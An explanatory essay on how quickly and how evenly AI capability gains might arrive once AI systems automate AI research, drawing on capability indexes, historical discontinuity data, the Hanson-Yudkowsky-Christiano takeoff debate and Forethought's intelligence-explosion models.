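# The timing of AI progress under automated research: quick succession or irregular intervals

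## What it means for gains to come fast, steadily or irregularly

Automated research is AI research in which AI systems do some or all of the work of proposing, running and judging experiments. It produces better AI systems, which can do more of the research, so many people in the field expect automation to speed up AI progress. The timing of the gains is less clear. They might come at shorter and shorter intervals, or they might still come unevenly, with several in one month and then none for half a year.

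The idea that gains could come fast is much older than the methods now in use. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would bring an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that many later accounts also pictured a rapid move to full automation. Automation today is partial, with researchers using AI to speed up their own work on AI.

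### How developers improve a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Developers train it in two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, and training adjusts its internal numbers so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills this stage teaches. Developers also surround the model with a harness, software that gives it tools and manages its work. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the model as getting its knowledge from pretraining, gaining access to that knowledge through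 later training, and applying it through the harness. A capability gain, meaning a rise in what the best systems can do on a stated measure, can start in either training stage or in the harness.

Developers find most improvements by experiment. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new mix of training data, tries it on small models, and keeps it if it still helps as the models grow. People or AI systems must do the thinking and coding. The work also requires research compute, which is the computing power a company uses for experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users. Adding more AI researchers does not increase the supply of chips.

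Better methods can stand in for more chips, however. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If a new method reaches the same result with half the computation, effective compute doubles without any more chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency gains by training small models on combinations of published model designs and public data collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. On ten fairly easy benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), they attributed a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model designs.

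*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) splits the research process into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Automation can range from a human team asking a model for hypotheses and doing everything else to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. In between, human work may shift towards checking that the experiments were sound, so a company can automate most of its coding and still wait for people to decide what to run next.

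### Rate, size and spacing

The average rate of progress is the total gain divided by the time it took. A score that rises 12 points in two years has an average rate of 6 points a year, whether it rose by one point every two months or by 6 points on each of two days. Distinguishing these histories requires knowing the size of each gain and the interval, or time between one gain and the next on the same measure. The average rate can increase without the gains becoming more evenly spread over time.

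Dates and scores alone are not enough to identify what caused a change in the rate of progress. If the average rate doubles in a year when a company's AI systems took over much of its coding, the company may also have doubled its research compute that year, or its human researchers may have found a new training method. The research organisation Epoch AI faced this problem with an acceleration it found around 2024 on three of four capability measures. Within a few months, developers had given models more computing power at the time of use, made heavier use of reinforcement learning, and released models that write out their reasoning.

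### Five patterns

The table shows five hypothetical histories of a score that normally rises one point a month. Every 6 points counts as one gain.

| Pattern | Months between successive gains | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 6, 6, 6, 6 | The same rate continues |
| Jump | 6, 6, 0, 0, 6, 6 | The level is higher, the rate is the old one |
| Change of slope | 6, 6, 3, 3, 3, 3 | The new rate lasts |
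| Shrinking intervals | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | Each gain takes less time than the one before |
| Random arrivals | 1, 9, 2, 15, 3 | The average holds, but no single wait is predictable |

A recent jump is easy to confuse with a recent change of slope. In the table, both happen at month 12. The jump adds 12 points at once, after which the score keeps rising by one point a month, while the change of slope raises the rate to two points a month. Both scores are 36 points above the start at month 24, but by month 36 the first has gained 48 points and the second 60. Real data are also noisy and often sparse. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew a graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models that METR, a nonprofit evaluator of AI systems, had published. METR's analysis was evidence against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the points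 quite well. That combination implies a different future from a pure change of slope, because part of the rise happens only once.

A change of slope is easier to fit with more data on both sides of the break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to data on OpenAI's models, the later one about seven times as steep. But the claim that a rate rose and stayed higher is weaker than the claim that it keeps rising.

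The idea of an "intelligence explosion" is based on shrinking intervals between gains. If the first gain takes 6 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, gains arrive at months 6, 9, 10.5, 11.25 and so on. The intervals 6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … add up to 12 months, so in theory an unlimited number of gains fits into one year. Physical limits mean the pattern would have to break before month 12, but progress could be dramatic until then.

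Intervals can keep shrinking without adding up to a finite time. For example, intervals of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.2 months (6 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) get shorter every time, but if the pattern continues, their sum grows without limit. Ten gains take about 17.6 months and a hundred take about 31. Whether the total is finite depends on how quickly the intervals shrink, which depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to find the next.

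### Random arrivals and chance clusters

The last row of the table needs more explanation because people are poor at recognising chance. Suppose that a discovery is equally likely on any day, whatever happened on the days before, and that the mean interval is 60 days. The intervals then follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability of waiting longer than *t* days is e^(−*t*/60). The chance that an interval is shorter than 15 days is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%, and the chance that it is longer than 120 days is e^(−2), or about 14%.

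Short intervals are common because a long one requires many days in a row without a discovery, and each further day is another chance for one to occur. Half of all intervals are therefore shorter than 42 days, although a few very long ones raise the mean to 60. In any six successive intervals, there is about a 78% chance that at least one is shorter than 15 days. The average is about six discoveries a year, but even with no change in the underlying process, roughly 16% of years have nine or more and 14% have three or fewer.

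A cluster of discoveries is weak evidence of acceleration, and so is a short run of shrinking intervals between discoveries. Three independent intervals from the same distribution can fall in six orders of length, all equally likely, so chance alone makes each interval shorter than the one before it one time in six. With four intervals, this happens one time in 24.

Progress can also be both fast and irregular. If automated research halves the mean interval between advances from 60 days to 30, but advances still arrive at random, progress is twice as fast. Yet about 14% of the waits still last longer than the old average of 60 days. During one of those waits, someone could easily conclude that progress had stalled.

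The coefficient of variation measures how uneven the intervals between gains are. It is the standard deviation of the intervals (their typical distance from the mean) divided by their mean. A fixed schedule gives 0, and random arrivals give 1 in the long run. Intervals of 50, 60 and 70 days have a coefficient of about 0.14. Intervals of 5, 25 and 150 days have the same mean, 60 days, but a coefficient of about 1.07. Dividing by the mean allows unevenness to be compared between a field where results come every few weeks and one where they come every few years.

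The coefficient does not depend on the order of the intervals. The jump and the shrinking intervals in the table both have a coefficient of about 0.71, so a test for acceleration also has to look at the sequence. With only a handful of intervals, the coefficient is also very rough, since one long wait can dominate it.

### Three measures of AI progress

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on 41 benchmarks. The reason for combining them is that any one benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty. In Epoch AI's data the original GPT-4 of March 2023 answered 92% of a set of school-level arithmetic problems and 1% of a set of competition problems. GPT-5, in August 2025, answered 91% of the competition problems and 27% of a much harder collection. Neither the easiest nor the hardest set could measure the distance between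 the two models, but a chain of overlapping tests can. The index does this with the formula

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models, and σ an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the results together.

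ECI scores have meaning only relative to one another. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and intends a 10-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on it. New results can shift the scores of old models because the fit uses all the data at once. The index dates models by their release, and companies choose when to release them. In Epoch AI's record, five successive new highs from October 2025 to March 2026 came 61, 42, 23, 56 and 28 days after the previous one, with gains of 0.3 to 2.8 points.

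The time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. In AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein explains the method using Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is the time people need, and the model may finish much sooner. A model with a five-hour horizon still fails about half of the five-hour tasks. The same model has a shorter horizon if the required success rate is 80%.

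Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Raschka works through the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss is the average, over all predicted tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the probabilities for the last three words were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the three logarithms would be 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss would be 1.39. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because raising e to that power gives the perplexity. Here the perplexity is 4, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

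Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. But the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the loss varies with the test text and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so it is hard to compare between companies.

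### Why the choice of scale matters

The same history can be steady on one scale and accelerating on another. Suppose a model's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every 6 months. Counted in doublings, the intervals are always 6 months. Counted in added hours, the intervals shrink. Going from one hour to two takes 6 months, from two to three 3.5 months, from three to four 2.5 months, and from four to five 1.9 months. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that one doubling of the horizon corresponded to about 5 points on the index, so this history would also be a straight line there.

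How large a speedup appears depends on the measure used. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, reports that the doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5. The yearly growth factor roughly tripled, from about 3.3 to about 10, while the doublings came only twice as fast.

Some scales make steady progress look like a sudden leap. Consider a task of 100 steps that fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes the task. At 99% per step it succeeds in about 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in about 90%. Success on the whole task jumps even though the error rate per step falls by the same factor of ten each time. A ceiling has the opposite effect, because once models answer almost every question on a benchmark, further gains cannot raise the score by much.

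Measures of progress also do not always move together. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) describe loss as smooth and highly predictable, but only weakly tied to performance on the tasks people care about. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3's capability score was much higher, at 149 compared with 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

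Tracking progress by dated events, such as the solution of a named mathematical problem, does not require choosing a scale, because the intervals between events are measured in days. However, a count of events gives a minor result the same weight as a major one, and somebody still has to decide which events to include.

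## How earlier technologies advanced, and what that suggests about AI

The history of technology gives a rough idea of how often progress comes in large steps, though the estimate depends on which technologies one looks at and how one measures their progress. If most technologies improved smoothly, a forecaster who expects sudden gains in AI needs some reason to think AI is different.

### A search for abrupt progress

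AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for cases of unusually abrupt progress in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it extended until 2020. The investigation covers 38 trends (37 by another of the group's counts), from the length of bridges to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers measured a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

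The researchers counted discontinuities of 10 years or more and classed those of 100 years or more as large. They called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it.

Because the method subtracts the years that have passed, it detects gains that run ahead of a trend but not long waits followed by catching up. Suppose the same record stands still for 50 years and then rises by 100 units in a day. The gain is worth 50 years of progress and 50 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. A technology could therefore advance at very irregular intervals without a single discontinuity in this sense.

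AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities, produced by 63 events. Of the discontinuities, 39 were large, and ten of the events produced one that was both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
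| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
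| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Another five events produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. One was the 1956 flight of the Fairey Delta 2, which put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. In the remaining 48 cases, the earlier data were too noisy, short or sparse for the departure from trend to be remarkable.

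Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. They relied on a newly discovered physical process, and a chain reaction requires a minimum mass of material, so a smaller version of the same bomb would not have worked.

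The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was also a jump, but it came from gradual progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, when the Wright brothers' machine could reach about 30 miles an hour. If that machine had had enough range to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. No aeroplane had the range until 1919, so the first non-stop crossing added sixteen years of improvement to the transatlantic speed record at once, and was about four times as fast as the fastest regular liner. Long-range missiles followed a similar course, and Grace suggests that someone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

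### What happened after the jumps

Progress in superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough, jumped and sped up at about the same time. After their discovery in 1911, the highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by about 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a ceramic material raised the record to more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, and the average rate of increase became 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity, or sudden jump. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it is real, a jump is a warning that faster progress may follow.

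Other jumps led to long waits. After five record-breaking pyramids went up within about a century, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month, and the next working cable took eight more years, mostly because the project lacked support. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

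The rate of progress can also change without a jump. Around the time jet-propelled vehicles arrived, the land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles an hour per year to rising 164, but no single record was ten years ahead of the overall average.

The trends closest to AI were smooth. The rating of the best chess program rose from 1984 to 2018 without ever jumping ahead by ten years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. The chess data have only one point per year, so they cannot show whether improvements within a year came evenly or all in one month. AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012, was also less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, but this is weak evidence because the contest had only two earlier years of data. Telecommunications capacity also grew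 smoothly.

### How the choice of cases affects the result

The 38 trends were not a random sample. The researchers were looking for discontinuities and expected their collection to contain too many of them. AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, personal contacts, a cash bounty, and an image search for graphs with abrupt rises. It left about fifty of these unexamined or unfinished.

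Twelve of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound on the rate for similar technologies. *A prior for technological discontinuities* surveyed 50 technologies and found a "big" discontinuity in 12. It guesses that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 4 in 50, or 8%. The guess isn't based on data, but it shows how far the figure can fall when different technologies are chosen.

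On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. Most progress therefore came in smaller steps, even in a collection biased towards large ones.

How large an advance looks depends as much on the measure as on the technology. The 1858 telegraph's jump of 2,085 years applies only to short messages, because it took 16 hours to send 98 words and a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in power per unit of weight but not clearly an advance in cost. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes fit a curve that rises towards infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

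Measures that nobody was mainly trying to improve jumped much more often. AI Impacts classed 16 of its measures as product features, meaning useful qualities of a product that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Six measures were close to a product's main purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person could clean in a day, and none had a large discontinuity. If AI follows this pattern, scores on an obscure benchmark should jump more often than a broad measure that many companies are trying to raise.

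### Hanson's case for many small advances

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI research is unlikely to be more "lumpy" than research in general. AI Impacts' *Robin Hanson on the futurist focus on AI* explains lumpiness as the degree to which progress comes from a few big improvements instead of a steady trickle. Hanson reads the academic literature on innovation as showing that most of the value usually lies in many small innovations, though he accepts exceptions, including nuclear weapons. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he applies the same reasoning to intelligence, which he thinks depends on many tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks.

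In 2018 Hanson proposed a way to test whether progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, meaning that it depends more on a few great advances than progress in other fields does. Important papers tend to receive more citations, so a lumpy field should have its citations concentrated in a few papers. Because researchers in some fields cite one another more than in others, the test divides each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Earlier research had found that after this correction, most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of citations. If machine learning were unusually lumpy, a larger share of its papers should have many times the average. Hanson predicted that it would not differ much from other fields, but he did not run the comparison.

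The shared curve is very uneven, with a few papers far above the average, so a typical result for machine learning would not mean that its advances are all small. Hanson also acknowledged that citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field more than the size of its contribution. Evenly spread contributions can still have an abrupt combined effect. The first nuclear bomb depended on many separate improvements, and there was no nuclear explosion until the last necessary one was in place.

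Even a successful test would provide little evidence about timing, because it measures the sizes of advances and not the intervals between them. Suppose a field publishes one important paper a month for a year, and one of the twelve receives half the citations. The distribution of citations would be the same if all twelve had appeared in a single week.

Sizes do affect how steady the total looks from year to year. Suppose advances arrive at random, *N* a year on average, and *c* is the coefficient of variation of their sizes. The typical variation in a year's total progress, as a fraction of its average, is then

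√((1 + *c*²) / *N*).

With 100 advances a year of equal size, the total typically varies by 10%. If the sizes are very uneven, with *c* equal to 3, it varies by about 32%. With 1,000 such uneven advances a year, the variation falls back to 10%. A field can therefore have very unequal advances and still progress smoothly if it has enough of them.

### Yudkowsky's case for a few decisive insights

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of advanced AI, has argued against Hanson's view since 2008. One of his examples is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It played better than an earlier version while discarding the human knowledge that version had relied on. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should barely change anyone's estimate of how often such events occur, although two in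 a row would be stronger evidence.

Yudkowsky argues more broadly that some inventions depend on a missing idea, and that improving everything else achieves little until someone finds it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of both debates, summarises his view that the Wright brothers built the first aircraft that could fly under power, rather than a larger version of one that had failed. His most important example is human evolution. Human brains are biologically close to chimpanzee brains, but humans developed mathematics and spacecraft. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that a modest change in design can produce a very wide range of abilities.

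He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the one before, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 generations. If the multiplier is 1.001, it grows by about the same factor. A tiny change in the design can therefore determine whether the reaction dies out or explodes. The comparison alone does not show whether AI research has such a threshold, which is a question for mathematical models of the feedback.

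A related argument is that a smooth graph can hide the events people care about. The language models that led up to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, mostly continued an existing trend in predicting text. Yet GPT-3 could do things that nobody had been able to forecast from its prediction score. Gwern, an online writer quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, adds that long trends consist of many S-shaped curves, one for each method. A method improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The overall trend stays smooth only if the next method arrives in time. If it is late, progress stalls until it arrives.

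### Christiano's reply about crowded fields

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that AI progress could become extremely fast but expects it to speed up gradually. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that making a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than making the thing itself. If the finished product would be very valuable, the slightly worse one is valuable too, so someone will probably build it first. Christiano predicts that the world economy will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. This would be gradual only in a relative sense, since the economy has recently taken about 25 years to double. In 2021, when he debated Yudkowsky, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

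Christiano's argument depends on how many people are working on a problem and how much money they have. Few people were trying to build aeroplanes in 1903, and the first ones had little commercial value, so two brothers could get far ahead of everyone else. Christiano explains AlphaGo similarly, as the result of a large company putting serious effort into a problem that had previously attracted little. In a field with heavy investment, many teams try the obvious improvements, so a large gain is less likely to go unnoticed. He answers the example of human evolution in the same way. Natural selection was not selecting for scientific ability, whereas AI companies are trying to produce useful systems and will take easy gains when they find them.

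The data from AI Impacts are consistent with this argument, since the measures closest to a product's purpose had the fewest jumps. But AI Impacts did not measure how many people or how much money each field had, and Grace lists the effect of effort on discontinuities as an open question. The pattern could have other causes, such as the ease of building one very large ship.

Critics of Christiano's argument object that its predictions depend on how one defines a field. Powered flight was uncrowded in 1903, but flight in general already included balloons and airships. If a small team makes a breakthrough in AI using an unfamiliar method, a supporter of the argument can say afterwards that AI was crowded but the new method was not. Models that write out their reasoning, one of several changes around the time of the 2024 acceleration, could count as a new field with few researchers or as the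 product of a very crowded one. Because supporters can explain either outcome this way, the argument is of little use for predicting a particular jump.

One answer is to choose the boundary in advance and count failures as well as successes. A start-up that overtakes a large company looks like a sudden jump, but the average across all start-ups, including the many that fail, may be unremarkable. Progress is usually more irregular in narrow fields than in broad ones, where gains and delays in different areas partly cancel out. Christiano adds that new methods generally start out worse than the old ones and improve for a while before overtaking them. If so, anyone following both will see the change coming, as with rockets and aeroplanes. This is harder when companies develop methods in secret, because outsiders see only the finished result.

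Both men also chose examples that suited them. Yudkowsky's included nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaGo, while Christiano's included chess programs, the Industrial Revolution and ships. Ships help Christiano's case less than they might seem to, because the *Great Eastern* was a large jump in ship size. The more systematic evidence supports a weaker version of Christiano's view, in which most progress is incremental but large jumps occur. After the study, Grace thought large jumps were more common than she had previously believed, though still not very common.

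### Older measurements of algorithms and computing power

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared gains from better algorithms, the step-by-step methods a program uses, with gains from better hardware. AI Impacts lists the domains as chess, Go, machine learning, factoring large numbers, and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. Algorithms contributed roughly 50 to 100% as much as hardware. For example, if faster computers had added 100 points to a chess program's rating, better algorithms would have added roughly 50 to 100 more.

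Grace found that most of the improvements were incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve "on the scale of years". This is useful evidence against frequent jumps worth many years of progress, but much weaker evidence about whether gains today come every month or in a burst twice a year. The study also covered research done by people, in fields far smaller than AI research has since become.

Steady growth in computing power may explain part of the smoothness. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes 49 to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power. In each area, every doubling of computing power raised performance by the same amount. If computing power doubles on a regular schedule, performance therefore improves steadily even when new ideas arrive irregularly. Progress may not stay this smooth if AI systems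 produce many more ideas while the supply of chips grows at its own pace.

### When the new researchers are copies

Automated research could quickly add a very large number of researchers, since a company that has trained one capable system can run many copies of it. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across most tasks) argues that this copying probably would not cause a jump in progress by itself. Software has always been easy to copy, and a new program usually replaces a slightly worse one that was already running on many machines. Copying could, however, amplify a jump with another cause.

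Christiano's argument about crowding seems to imply smoother progress as the number of artificial researchers rises. More researchers can try more ideas, find small improvements sooner and build a slightly worse version of an invention before the better one. By the formula above, ten times as many advances a year would cut the variation in yearly progress to about a third.

But that formula assumes that advances arrive independently, and copies of one AI system may not work independently. This is an inference from arguments about human researchers, not a finding from experiments on AI systems. People have different training, habits and hunches, so when one group misses an idea, another may find it. Copies of one model have the same training and may all dismiss the same promising idea. Adding more copies would then speed up the work they already do well without helping them find the ideas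 they all miss.

If the results of *n* researchers have an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their combined output varies as much as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent researchers. With a correlation of only 0.1, the output of 10,000 AI copies would vary as much as that of about 10 independent researchers. The 0.1 is illustrative, and a company could lower the correlation by giving copies different instructions or using several different models.

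Copies of an AI model could also lose their shared blind spots all at once. When a company replaces the model with a better one, or when one copy finds a way around an obstacle and passes it on, thousands of copies can use the improvement the same day. Human researchers usually learn a new method at different times and spend months adapting to it. Progress could therefore be faster on average when copies do the research, but still alternate between long waits and sudden bursts of advances.

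## Mathematical models of AI research that feeds on itself

When AI systems do AI research, better systems do more of it, which brings the next improvement sooner. But the easiest improvements tend to come first, so each further one takes more work. I. J. Good considered only the first effect when he wrote in a 1965 essay that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this passage in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and answer that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short.

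In his 1985 paper *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a community of machines that did AI research and doubled its own speed in four years, then two, then one, and so on. The intervals add up to eight years, and he called the end of the series the "infinity point". The halving assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Later models replace that assumption with a quantity that researchers can try to measure.

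### From research effort to the length of an interval

Let *S* be software efficiency, meaning how much AI systems can do with a given set of chips, and let *C* be all the research effort ever spent on improving it. The model assumes that

*S* = *C*^*r*.

The exponent *r*, the returns to software research, is the number of times *S* doubles when *C* doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the total research effort makes software four times as efficient. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define *r* this way in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They also count gains in ability, so an improvement that makes AI systems as useful as twice as many copies of the old ones counts as one doubling of *S*.

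Doubling *S* requires multiplying *C* by 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, the research they complete each month is proportional to *S*. They therefore work twice as fast during each doubling as they did at the same point in the previous one. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed shows that each doubling takes

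2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

| *r* | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Months for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | Unlimited doublings within about 20.5 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6 | The same pace continues |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6 | Each doubling takes longer |

Improvements get harder to find in all three rows. The outcome depends on whether they get harder more slowly than the AI systems get faster, and the dividing line is *r* = 1. Solomonoff's halving is the extreme case in which *r* is infinite.

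Forethought illustrates the threshold with a single AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If that pattern continues, all the doublings together take no more than eight months.

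When *r* stays above 1, each interval is a fixed fraction of the last, so the intervals always add up to a finite total. In the milder pattern, the intervals shrink but their sum grows without limit. This can happen only if *r* falls towards 1. Eventually *r* has to fall, because a fixed set of chips cannot support unlimited ability.

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up, not how fast it is. Suppose one project has an *r* of 0.7 and completes its first doubling in one month, while another has an *r* of 2 and takes six months. After ten months, the first project has improved its software 32-fold and the second not quite fourfold, although only the second is accelerating. The second takes the lead after about a year and a half. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model built on development cycles, in which progress can be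 rapid without amplifying itself and self-amplification can begin before anyone can see an acceleration.

### Estimating *r* from human research

Researchers can estimate *r* before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For algorithms in general, Forethought uses a median efficiency gain of 28% a year. Employment in programming and the number of computer science degrees in the United States grew by about 7% a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. Eth and Davidson put little weight on this figure because counts of programmers and graduates are a poor guide to how much research went into algorithms.

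Their best evidence comes from image recognition systems. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of these systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and used the number of researchers in the field to measure research effort. Its central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling would take 18% less time than the one before. At 0.8, each would take 19% more time, and at 2.4, 33% less.

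Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson considered these estimates less relevant to frontier AI.

They then adjusted for gains that the image recognition data leave out, such as better training after pretraining and new abilities, and estimated a range of about 1 to 4. Holding the supply of chips fixed lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2. A value of 0.5 implies that each doubling takes twice as long as the last, while a value of 2 implies the 20.5-month explosion in the table.

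### A simulation of full automation

Davidson and Thomas Houlden turned these estimates into probabilities in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays constant after that. Each of the simulation's many runs draws four inputs at random from these ranges and calculates the path of progress.

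| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in powers of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from adding researchers, *p* | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far smaller than the 900-fold increase in thinking. In the simplest version of the model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, because people or systems working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15. Davidson and Houlden cite five AI researchers whose answers imply a speed-up of about 10, but to be cautious they use a lower median of 8 in the simulation.

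The last input, *p*, changes the doubling-time formula. It is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers suddenly doubles. At the median of 0.3, twice as many researchers raise the pace by only 23%. Each doubling of software then takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the one before. The simpler formula is the special case in which *p* is 1. The threshold is still *r* = 1, but the intervals change much more slowly. With an *r* of 2 and a first doubling of 6 months, the next two take 5.4 and 4.9 months, and the total is about 61 months instead of 20.5.

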